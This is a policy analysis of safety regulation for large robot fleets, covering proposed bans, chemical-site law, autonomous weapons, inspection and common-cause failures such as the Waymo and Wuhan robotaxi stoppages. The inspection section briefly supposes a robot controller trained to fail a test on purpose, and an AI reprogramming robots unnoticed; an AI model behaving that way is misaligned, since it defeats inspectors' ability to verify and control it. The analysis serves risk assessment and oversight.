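Vermeer and colleagues offer a menu of nine bans and mandates for mobile robots. They present these as examples that would need more work.

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AGI in robot controllers | A hijacked robot that plans its own attack | Nobody has an agreed test for AGI |
| Ban AGI from building or downloading controllers without human approval | AI reprogramming robots unnoticed | People cannot read a learned controller before approving it |
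| Ban wireless reception except from authorised sources | Hijacking by radio while the robot works | A thief with stolen credentials looks authorised |
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Injuries and some kinds of sabotage | Some jobs need the force |
| Allow updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Tampering by radio, and faulty updates in mid-task | Someone who controls the maker's servers can use the stations too |
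| Require secure wireless access for human controllers | A stray robot that nobody can steer | A hijacker who gets in can steer it as well |
| Require receivers for keep-away signals | Robots wandering near refineries or aircraft | Hijacked software can ignore the signal |
| Require remote safe shutdown | A malfunction or hijacking that goes on and on | A false signal could stop a whole fleet |
| Require a beacon giving location and status | Confusion about which robots are working normally | A hijacked robot can broadcast that all is well |

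One item bans most wireless reception, while three others require wireless receivers. The paper avoids an outright contradiction by exempting an encrypted channel to an authorised human controller. But every required receiver also gives attackers a way into the robot, and the robot would have to verify keep-away signals from thousands of transmitters at refineries, airports and storage sites.

The conflict shrinks if the law distinguishes between receivers by what they can make a robot do. A receiver that can only cut power to the motors, on a circuit separate from the main software, is fairly safe to require. A hijacker who controls the software cannot disable the receiver, and a thief who steals its key can only stop robots. Stopping can still do harm if the robot is a drone in flight or has just opened a valve. A receiver that lets someone steer the robot is much more dangerous, because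 it gives a successful intruder the control that the ban on wireless reception was meant to deny. Drones may need such a receiver so that they can land, but the need is less clear for a warehouse humanoid.

Wired updating gives only limited time to stop a malicious release. Each robot in the example fleet works about 11 hours a day and probably plugs in at least once, so a release sent through the maker's own chargers could reach most of the 100,000 robots within about a day. That is still better than minutes if somebody is watching for such a release.

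The ban on AGI in controllers depends on the radio rules, because without them a robot with simple onboard software could comply with the ban while taking instructions from a much more capable system in a data centre. The limits on speed and torque are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can measure them. They would suit robots in shops and warehouses, but a robot used to turn stiff valves needs more torque.

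### Cost, enforcement and evasion

Vermeer and colleagues have doubts about the options they list. The abilities that make a robot dangerous if hijacked are usually the ones that make it worth buying, and they find "few—if any" broad restrictions that would carry no economic cost. They also fear that Chinese companies could dominate the market, which would make the security problem worse. Heavy rules on American manufacturers might contribute to that dominance.

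They also worry about enforcement. Governments, makers and users would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Even then, criminals could build forbidden robots, law-abiding companies could design machines that met the wording of the law but defeated its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots.

A ban could still help prevent the catastrophe in the paper even if criminals ignore it. That catastrophe requires a very large number of robots with a shared flaw, and only a large manufacturer can supply those. A ban is easier to enforce against large manufacturers because they have known addresses, bank accounts and customers they could lose. Someone who builds an illegal robot in a garage may kill people with it, but won't have a million copies that could be hijacked.

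The losses from a ban also depend heavily on how broad it is. Keeping every humanoid out of chemical plants would reduce the example fleet's robot-hours by 0.5% and put about 1,000 people back into dangerous jobs, which a regulator would have to weigh against the risk to the neighbours. A ban on humanoids with hands would destroy the maker's business.

### Tonnes, reports and distance

Chemical regulators have restricted hazards by place for decades. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by how many tonnes of each dangerous substance they hold or are likely to hold. The thresholds for chlorine are 10 tonnes for the lower tier and 25 for the upper. For ammonia they are 50 and 200 tonnes, and for phosgene, which is far more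 poisonous, they are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. Methyl isocyanate, the gas released in the Bhopal disaster, puts a site directly into the upper tier at 0.15 tonnes.

The rules still apply to a company that keeps slightly less than the limit of several different poisons. The site divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the results, and it is covered if the sum is 1 or more. For example, a plant with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 0.4 tonnes of phosgene is below both upper-tier thresholds, but 15/25 plus 0.4/0.75 is 1.13, so the upper-tier rules apply. Under the directive, a site may ignore stocks of up to 2% of the threshold only if they are kept where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

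The operator of an upper-tier site must write a safety report describing the major accidents that could happen, how likely they are or what would cause them, how far the harm would reach, and what equipment would limit it. The causes must include events outside the site, such as a fire at a neighbouring plant. The operator must also have a procedure for managing changes to the plant. Planning authorities must keep suitable distances between such sites and homes or public buildings, although the directive doesn't specify a distance in metres.

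The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that the directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. Over the four years to 2022, nine countries closed 67 sites because of seriously deficient safety measures. Inspectors visited only 65% of upper-tier sites every year and the rest on schedules based on risk. As of 2022, local authorities had not tested 21% of the emergency plans in the previous three years, which many blamed on the pandemic.

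The Commission credits the directive with keeping accidents rare, at 22 major accidents a year. That number appears to come from dividing all 87 events in its database by four, and 24 of those were near misses. The database lists 62 major accidents for the period, or roughly one for every 700 years that a site operates, and more may appear as investigations finish. The term "major" covers a single death or €2 million of damage on site, so most were far from catastrophes. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many accidents the rules prevented. Still, only one of the 40 deaths in the Commission's total happened off site, which is what one would hope to see if distance and emergency equipment do their job. (The Commission's yearly chart adds up to only 24 deaths, so even this is shaky.)

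### The 500 robots under chemical-site law

Suppose one of the ten plants holds 30 tonnes of chlorine and brings in 50 humanoids. It remains an upper-tier site, because its legal classification depends on how much chlorine it holds, not on who or what operates the valves. The safety report has to cover operational and external causes of accidents. A hijacked robot fits either category, but the report will cover that risk only if the operator thinks of it.

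The rules on managing change fit less well. A sensible plant manager would treat the arrival of 50 humanoids as a change to the process, but the maker can also change the robots' behaviour with an overnight software release, without anyone at the plant modifying anything. A regulator could close this gap by treating a new release on robots at an upper-tier site as a change by the site's operator, who would then have to review it before the robots resume work near the tanks.

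Regulators could also use the two tiers to decide where humanoids may go, without having to settle whether the robots had AGI. Below the lower threshold, ordinary machinery law would be enough. At lower-tier sites, humanoids could fetch, clean and inspect but would have to stay out of reach of valves and tanks. At upper-tier sites, they could work near the tanks only if the operator showed in the safety report that gas would not reach the town in dangerous amounts, even if a hijacker took control of all the robots on the site and used them together to do as much damage as possible.

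Tonnage is a poor guide to some other hazards. The can of bear repellent that sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital was far below any tonnage threshold. Pathogens are dangerous in tiny quantities, so biosafety rules have to cover laboratory robots. Seveso III also excludes the transport of dangerous goods, so transport law governs a driverless tanker carrying 20 tonnes of chlorine.

Distance helps whatever causes a release, because a cloud of chlorine thins out the same way whether a robot or a rusty pipe released it. But distance does not keep robots out, since a humanoid at walking pace covers a kilometre in about 12 minutes. A geofence (a boundary that the robot's own software enforces) is only as trustworthy as that software, so to stop the other 99,500 robots from reaching the tanks, a plant needs gates and walls that they cannot get through.

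### Machines that copy themselves

Shutting down a plant or a whole fleet works only if someone can find all the machines. A robot that could build copies of itself in the wild might be impossible to recall, so people proposed prohibiting such machines long before anyone could build one. Nanotechnology researchers made most of these proposals, with molecular machines in mind. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, released its first public guidelines in June 2000 after a workshop the year before (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000). One principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

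A later draft by Jacobstein (2006), *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines the autonomous replicators that the rule covers as devices containing both the machinery to build copies of themselves and the instructions for doing so. A device that lacks either one cannot replicate on its own. In a "broadcast" design, the instructions are stored elsewhere and sent to the machine as encrypted messages. In a "vitamin" design, the machine needs a substance that does not occur in nature. Jacobstein also argues that factories don't need autonomous replicators, because specialised machines can make the same products more simply.

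The fear was that runaway replicators would consume all living things. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how quickly this could happen. The simplest such machine might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. To turn all the carbon in living things into copies, its descendants would need about 7 × 10^32 times its mass. Exponential growth would reach that mass in 76 copying times (the natural logarithm of 7 × 10^32), or a little over two hours.

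Real replicators would be slower. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release would need about a month to spread around the world, though an attacker could cut this to minutes with enough release points. A shortage of sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. An attacker could not avoid the heat released by breaking down living matter. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, and faster ones would cause more warming and be detected sooner. Freitas concludes that people monitoring for replicators would have time to respond, and that such a machine is very unlikely to arise by accident because it would be so hard to design.

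All these numbers describe machines that nobody has built. In a 2004 review of nanotechnology for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They wanted regulators to focus on more immediate problems, such as whether loose nanoparticles are toxic. Early detection also helps only if there is a defence to deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a protective swarm of nanomachines could itself attack the living world, and Jacobstein accepts that someone might reprogram such a swarm to attack itself.

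Supporters of research on self-replicating machines opposed banning it. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a ban would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. Jacobstein prefers self-regulation and points to the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. These arguments concern research and leave room for a narrower ban on using autonomous replicators.

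For ordinary robots, a ban on autonomous replicators would have almost no economic cost today, because no robot on the market meets Jacobstein's definition. It may be one of the few restrictions that avoid the cost Vermeer and colleagues expect. But the definition is too narrow to rely on for long. A robot factory that made everything except its computer chips would not count as an autonomous replicator, yet it could multiply as fast as chips arrived. A regulator who tracked chip sales to it would know roughly how many robots there could be. A better trigger for regulation would be a rise in the share of its own components that a system can make, which is one of the 137 design properties that Freitas and Merkle catalogue. Regulators would then not have to wait until a system could make every part.

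### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons already exist, and no one can undo a strike on the wrong target. If the target belongs to another country, that country may retaliate before anyone has established that a machine made a mistake.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

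A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriots had faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. When real targets are so rare, many of the alarms from even a very accurate system will be false. A system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A person who has a minute to overrule a machine that is usually right will often fail to overrule it when it is wrong.

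Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that they be tested realistically. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon unless it is exempt. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the earlier version did not either.

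The exemptions from senior review matter because of the Patriot cases. According to DefenseScoop (2023), systems that defend installations against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A Patriot battery closely fits this description, yet in 2003 one mistook a Tornado jet with two men aboard for an uncrewed target. Missile defense does require speed, which gives a reason for the exemption, but the exemption relies on the supervising operator's judgment, which failed in the Tornado case.

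Critics also find the rest of the policy loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that neither version defines an "appropriate" level of judgment, and warns that the United States loses exclusive control of weapons it sells abroad. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", with little transparency. A robot regulator can still learn from the directive's structure. It requires a heavier review and senior approval for weapons with a specific, defined ability to choose and attack targets without further human input.

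International rules are further behind. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules on autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, wanted them to be legally binding (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes as a softened outcome. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed to start negotiating a rulebook at once. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

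NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the resulting rules may be binding or optional. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News. Both countries have large arms industries, so a treaty without them would not cover much of what it was meant to regulate.

An arms treaty would not stop a civilian from arming a robot. A 2018 US law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator allows it, and in 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Wider bans on civilians arming robots are easy to defend because civilians would lose so little. But a law against mounting a gun on a robot was written for machines without hands, and someone could easily get around it by having a humanoid hold the gun.

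### What an inspector could check

These prohibitions depend partly on outsiders being able to detect violations, and arms control has the longest experience with this. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and radioactive, which makes them easier to track. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. The system has failed where states hid whole facilities, as Iraq did before 1991, and many states have since accepted inspections beyond the sites they declare.

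The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to enforce because ordinary industry uses some of the same substances. Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Companies therefore declare what they make above certain quantities, and inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

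The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Talks on creating an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Counting stocks or fermenters proves little, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days and the same fermenters make vaccines and weapons.

Robot hardware is more like the chemical case and robot software more like the biological one. An inspector can see whether a robot has hands, measure its torque, find its radio and identify its computer. Software has no physical features to inspect and can be copied for free. The inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the installed program and compare it with the version the maker registered, but a match proves only that the two are identical, not what the program will do. Only testing can give some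 idea of how a learned controller will behave, and a robot that fails to turn a valve during a test may have been trained to fail that test.

The number of robots is less of an obstacle to inspection than Vermeer and colleagues fear, at least for large violations. If 1% of the example fleet ran unregistered software, an inspector who checked 300 robots at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, almost regardless of the fleet's size. Small violations are much harder to detect. Finding one of ten altered robots among 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 26,000 checks, so it makes more sense to check all 500 robots in the chemical plants and sample the rest.

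A bigger problem is how quickly a fleet's software can change. Monthly checks on plutonium are useful because a state needs time to turn the metal into a bomb, but a fleet can pass an inspection in the morning and run different software by the afternoon. Prohibitions are therefore easier to police when they apply to things that take time to change, such as a robot's hands, its motors or the wall around a tank. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting another kind of hardware, the onboard computer, so that robots have only the processing power they need. But such a limit weakens as programmers fit more capable models into smaller computers, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it, including for robots already at work.

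## Finding out how many robots could fail at once

A random check of 300 robots can find unregistered software, but it can't reveal that the whole fleet will stop if one data centre loses power. To find weaknesses like that, analysts have to study what the robots share. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have methods for this. Recent incidents in two robotaxi fleets show what can happen when a company overlooks a shared weakness.

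### Working backwards from the disaster

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study whether the Minuteman missile could launch by accident, and nuclear engineers later used it to estimate how often a reactor core might melt.

At one of the ten chemical plants where the example fleet works, the disaster at the top of the tree is chlorine reaching the town. The analyst asks what would have to happen immediately before that. Suppose chlorine reaches the town only if a robot opens the wrong valve, an interlock fails to hold that valve shut, and a gas detector fails to close a second valve downstream. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an "and" gate. The robot might open the wrong valve because of a misread label, a hijacking or a badly trained controller. Any one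 of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate. The analyst continues until each branch ends in an event whose frequency someone can estimate.

If the plant's robots try to open a wrong valve once a year, and each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, both safeguards fail together once in a million demands. The plant would then have a release once in a million years, and the ten plants together would have one every 100,000 years. That rate is a tenth of a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years for the fleet.

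The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of events that are just enough to cause the disaster. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure, which aviation rules forbid for catastrophes. The plant would have one if the same server controlled the robots and both safeguards, because anyone who hijacked the server could open the valve and disable the safeguards. An analyst can find this flaw without knowing how often hijackings happen.

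### When safeguards fail together

The figure of one in a million assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Two gas sensors from one factory may have the same bad seal, and the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. Engineers usually account for such shared causes with the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming published in the 1970s. It assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once.

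Suppose beta is 5%. Shared causes then disable both safeguards in 1 in 20,000 demands (5% of 1 in 1,000). Independent failures add slightly less than 1 in a million. The safeguards therefore fail together about 50 times as often as the simple multiplication implies. The ten plants would have a release about once in 2,000 years, five times the limit.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would barely help. It would reduce the chance of all three failing independently to one in a billion, but the shared causes would still disable all three once in 20,000 demands. The money would be better spent on a safeguard that works differently, such as a spring-loaded valve that needs no electricity or software.

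For hardware, the industrial standard IEC 61508 has a checklist that gives values of beta from about 0.5% to 10%. Beta is higher for software. It is close to 100% for two copies of a program that receive the same input, because they will make the same mistake. Even separately written programs share mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. At least two versions failed together in 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. Two learned controllers trained on much the same data might share even more mistakes, although that would need testing.

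The same arithmetic applies to whole fleets. About 46,000 of the 100,000 robots in the example fleet are working at a typical moment. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. If they stall independently, about 46 will stall each hour, and an hour with 100 stalls will practically never happen. Now suppose that 5% of each robot's stalls come from something that stops every robot, such as a server failure. The average is still 46 an hour, but about once every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years, all 46,000 stop together. Until that happens, the maker's monthly statistics would look almost the same in both cases.

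### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees work best when accidents come from broken parts. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents in software-heavy systems happen even though every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors were known to give such signals, but nobody had told the programmers that the software should ignore them at that stage.

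Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and companies, with commands going down and information coming back up. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, shown here for a remote worker who tells a robotaxi to cross a junction and for a humanoid that shuts a valve.

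| How the command can be unsafe | Telling a robotaxi to cross | Shutting a valve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car blocks the junction | A leak continues |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The car drives into cross traffic | Pressure builds up behind the valve |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves after an ambulance is already stuck | Gas has already escaped |
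| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car halts halfway across | The valve stays half open |

Finally, analysts look for what could cause each unsafe command. A remote worker might fail to answer because the connection is down, because the screen shows an old picture, or because 200 other cars are waiting. Analysts can easily miss the last cause if the drawing contains only one car and one worker, so a regulator should ask for an analysis of the whole fleet.

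STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and analysts using it may miss some circumstances. A regulator who has to compare a fleet's risk of failure with a numerical limit still needs something like a fault tree. But STPA can reveal branches missing from the tree, which matters more when a missing branch could stop thousands of robots.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before crossing.

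In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to get the cars off the streets. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), so they could usually handle a dark junction, but the arrangement for answering their requests for help failed.

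Waits for remote help can grow quickly once cars send requests faster than staff can answer them. To use invented figures, suppose staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour. At 900 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 1,200 an hour, 200 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. After two hours, it takes 24 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. That may be plenty when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once.

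The delays also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. San Francisco's transport agency described these effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it filed on behalf of the emergency services as well. Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others hindered firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation itself. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, the mayor texted Waymo at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine, the first of five messages he sent in three hours.

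Accounts disagree about how many cars stalled, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. | How many of them got stuck |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes by those cars | How many different cars stopped |
| 63 or 64 | Stops that ended with a person retrieving the car | How many of those cars were blocking traffic |
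| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight | How many incidents nobody reported |

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That can't be right, because only 829 were in the area. The authority seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Hundreds of cars may have stalled, but nobody has published a count of the individual cars.

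Even the number of stops depends on what is counted as one. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, and requires detailed reports on those lasting two minutes or more. Waymo says that its 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as cars caught in ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Those stops were not necessarily short, since a car that waits half an hour for an answer and then drives away counts among the 96%.

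The most important figure for judging a common-cause failure is how many cars were stuck at the same moment, which can't be calculated from these numbers alone. If the stops lasted ten minutes on average and were spread evenly over the 11 hours, about 24 cars would have been stuck at any one time. If they all came within three hours, about 90 would have been stuck at once, or about 270 if they also lasted half an hour on average. The commission's reporting form includes the start and end of each stop, so its staff could work out the true peak, but the city can't because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first declined to give even the total.

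It's also hard to say how much of the disruption the robotaxis caused. The city found 42 reported incidents involving them, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it admits that it often cannot separate their effects from those of the blackout. Their effect on the ambulance is clearer, because dispatchers recorded which car was in the way and when they asked Waymo to move it.

Experts quoted by Smart Cities Dive called the failure foreseeable. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. An analyst using STPA would have had good reason to ask what happens when every car and every dispatcher needs an answer at the same time.

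Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the fleet that a whole region has lost power, so that cars don't have to send a request at each junction (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should help in a similar blackout. But the message has to reach the cars, and an earthquake could cut off communications as well as power. A mistaken message could also affect every car in the region, whereas a remote worker's mistake affects only one.

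The regulator has shown some interest in such plans. In an August 2026 letter, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) says its staff asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions. San Francisco wants emergency plans to be compulsory, to grow with the fleet, and to be tested in joint exercises.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

The failure in Wuhan, in central China, was probably more sudden. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police said that nobody was hurt and blamed a suspected system failure, but did not say which system had failed.

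The usual figure of about 100 cars is a fair estimate, but it isn't an official count and there is little evidence for it. Reuters (2026) traces "at least 100" to one traffic officer in a video published by a news outlet. A July article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives a range of 80 to 100 without naming a source.

The same article says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This fits EVMagz's report that customer-service staff told local media about network abnormalities. It also fits a passenger's account of being told about a network fault. But another customer-service worker claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Loss of contact is the best available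 explanation, though neither the police nor Baidu has confirmed it.

One passenger pressed the emergency button, got through in about ten seconds, and was able to open the door and leave. Another was reportedly stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Stopping is not necessarily safe when the traffic behind is moving fast, and the risk is greater when a hundred cars stop on the same evening.

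FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The next day a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. In early August the cars returned to some outer districts, away from the busy centre. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) lists three districts, the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Some users in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

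By early September Baidu still hadn't disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. An updated risk notice in its app did list network faults, power failures and hacking among the risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. Baidu's silence makes it harder for other companies to learn whether their own fleets have the same weakness. Outsiders also can't tell whether Baidu fixed the problem before service resumed in August or just moved the cars to quieter roads.

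The consequences reached beyond Wuhan. San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had resumed them by late July. Miller (2026), *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, published on an investors' website, dates the halt on new permits to 29 April. If these reports are correct, one company's failure also delayed its competitors.

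### China's rule on lost communications

On 30 July 2026 China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must drive without relying on that person within its permitted area.

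The draft sent for approval in June covered the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. According to the July article on Phoenix, it required the vehicle's own system to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote help fails, and didn't allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode's summary of the final text lists remote assistance among its subjects but doesn't give the wording on lost communications, so the clause may have changed.

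Such a rule would be an improvement because it would make the manufacturer plan for a lost connection before sale. But its effect depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. A car that loses its connection and stops in its lane has arguably responded on its own. A manufacturer could show that this is reasonable for one car on a quiet street without considering a hundred cars on a ring road. Designing a better response is a separate task, but the regulator can at least ask for the test to cover many cars at once.

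*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to China's rules, describes measures that took effect in Shanghai in October 2026 for cars in testing and demonstration projects. Under these measures, companies need one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval, and must send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. With one officer for three cars, at most a third of the fleet can have an officer's full attention during a blackout, which is still far better than a queue of hundreds. The 15-minute rule is harder to meet in a mass stoppage, since 100 stranded cars may need 100 people, who would have to get through the traffic jam.

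### What the example fleet shares

Both stoppages suggest a fairly simple exercise. The analyst lists everything that many robots depend on, then counts how many robots would be affected if any one item failed. Asking who else depends on that item is just as important, because those people may be the ones expected to deal with the failure.

| What the robots share | How many could fail together | What else might fail with them |
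|---|---|---|
| Software release | All 100,000 | Spare robots running the same release |
| The maker's servers | About 46,000 at work at a typical moment | The screens that remote staff use |
| A city's power or phone network | Every robot in that city | Traffic lights and emergency calls |
| One plant's wireless network | Up to 50 | Gas detectors on the same network |

The count gives an upper limit, and many failures would affect far fewer robots. A faulty release might affect only robots that encounter a certain kind of valve. The ones working at the time would stop or malfunction over several hours as each reached such a valve, which would give the maker time to intervene. A lost server connection could affect all the robots within seconds. The analyst therefore also needs to estimate how quickly each failure would spread and compare that with how quickly someone could notice it.

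The plants' wireless networks may deserve attention first, even though they rank last in the table by number of robots. If 46,000 humanoids stop in warehouses and shops, the cost will be enormous, but most people will be safe. Losing 50 in a chemical plant could be more dangerous, because some may be holding valves half open and the detectors that should warn the operators may have stopped sending signals too.

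The maker can test some of these dependencies cheaply. It could disconnect the robots at one warehouse from its servers for an hour and see what they do, or send remote staff ten times the usual number of requests during a drill. At a chemical plant, it would be safer to start with empty tanks. These tests can't show how often a real failure will happen, but they are a much better guide to its size than a diagram that assumes everyone will respond when called.

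### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that analysis could find every dangerous combination. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. A system is complex in this sense if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow put nuclear power and chemical plants among the systems with both properties.

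Perrow thought more safety equipment doesn't necessarily help, because it adds parts that can interact. Complex systems also need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow a central plan without delay. He believed no organisation could do both well, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could keep chemical plants if they were improved.

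Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, looked instead at organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow would expect. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a moving deck. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work and encouraged staff to report mistakes. They also seemed to get around Perrow's conflict over authority. A carrier normally runs on strict rank, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

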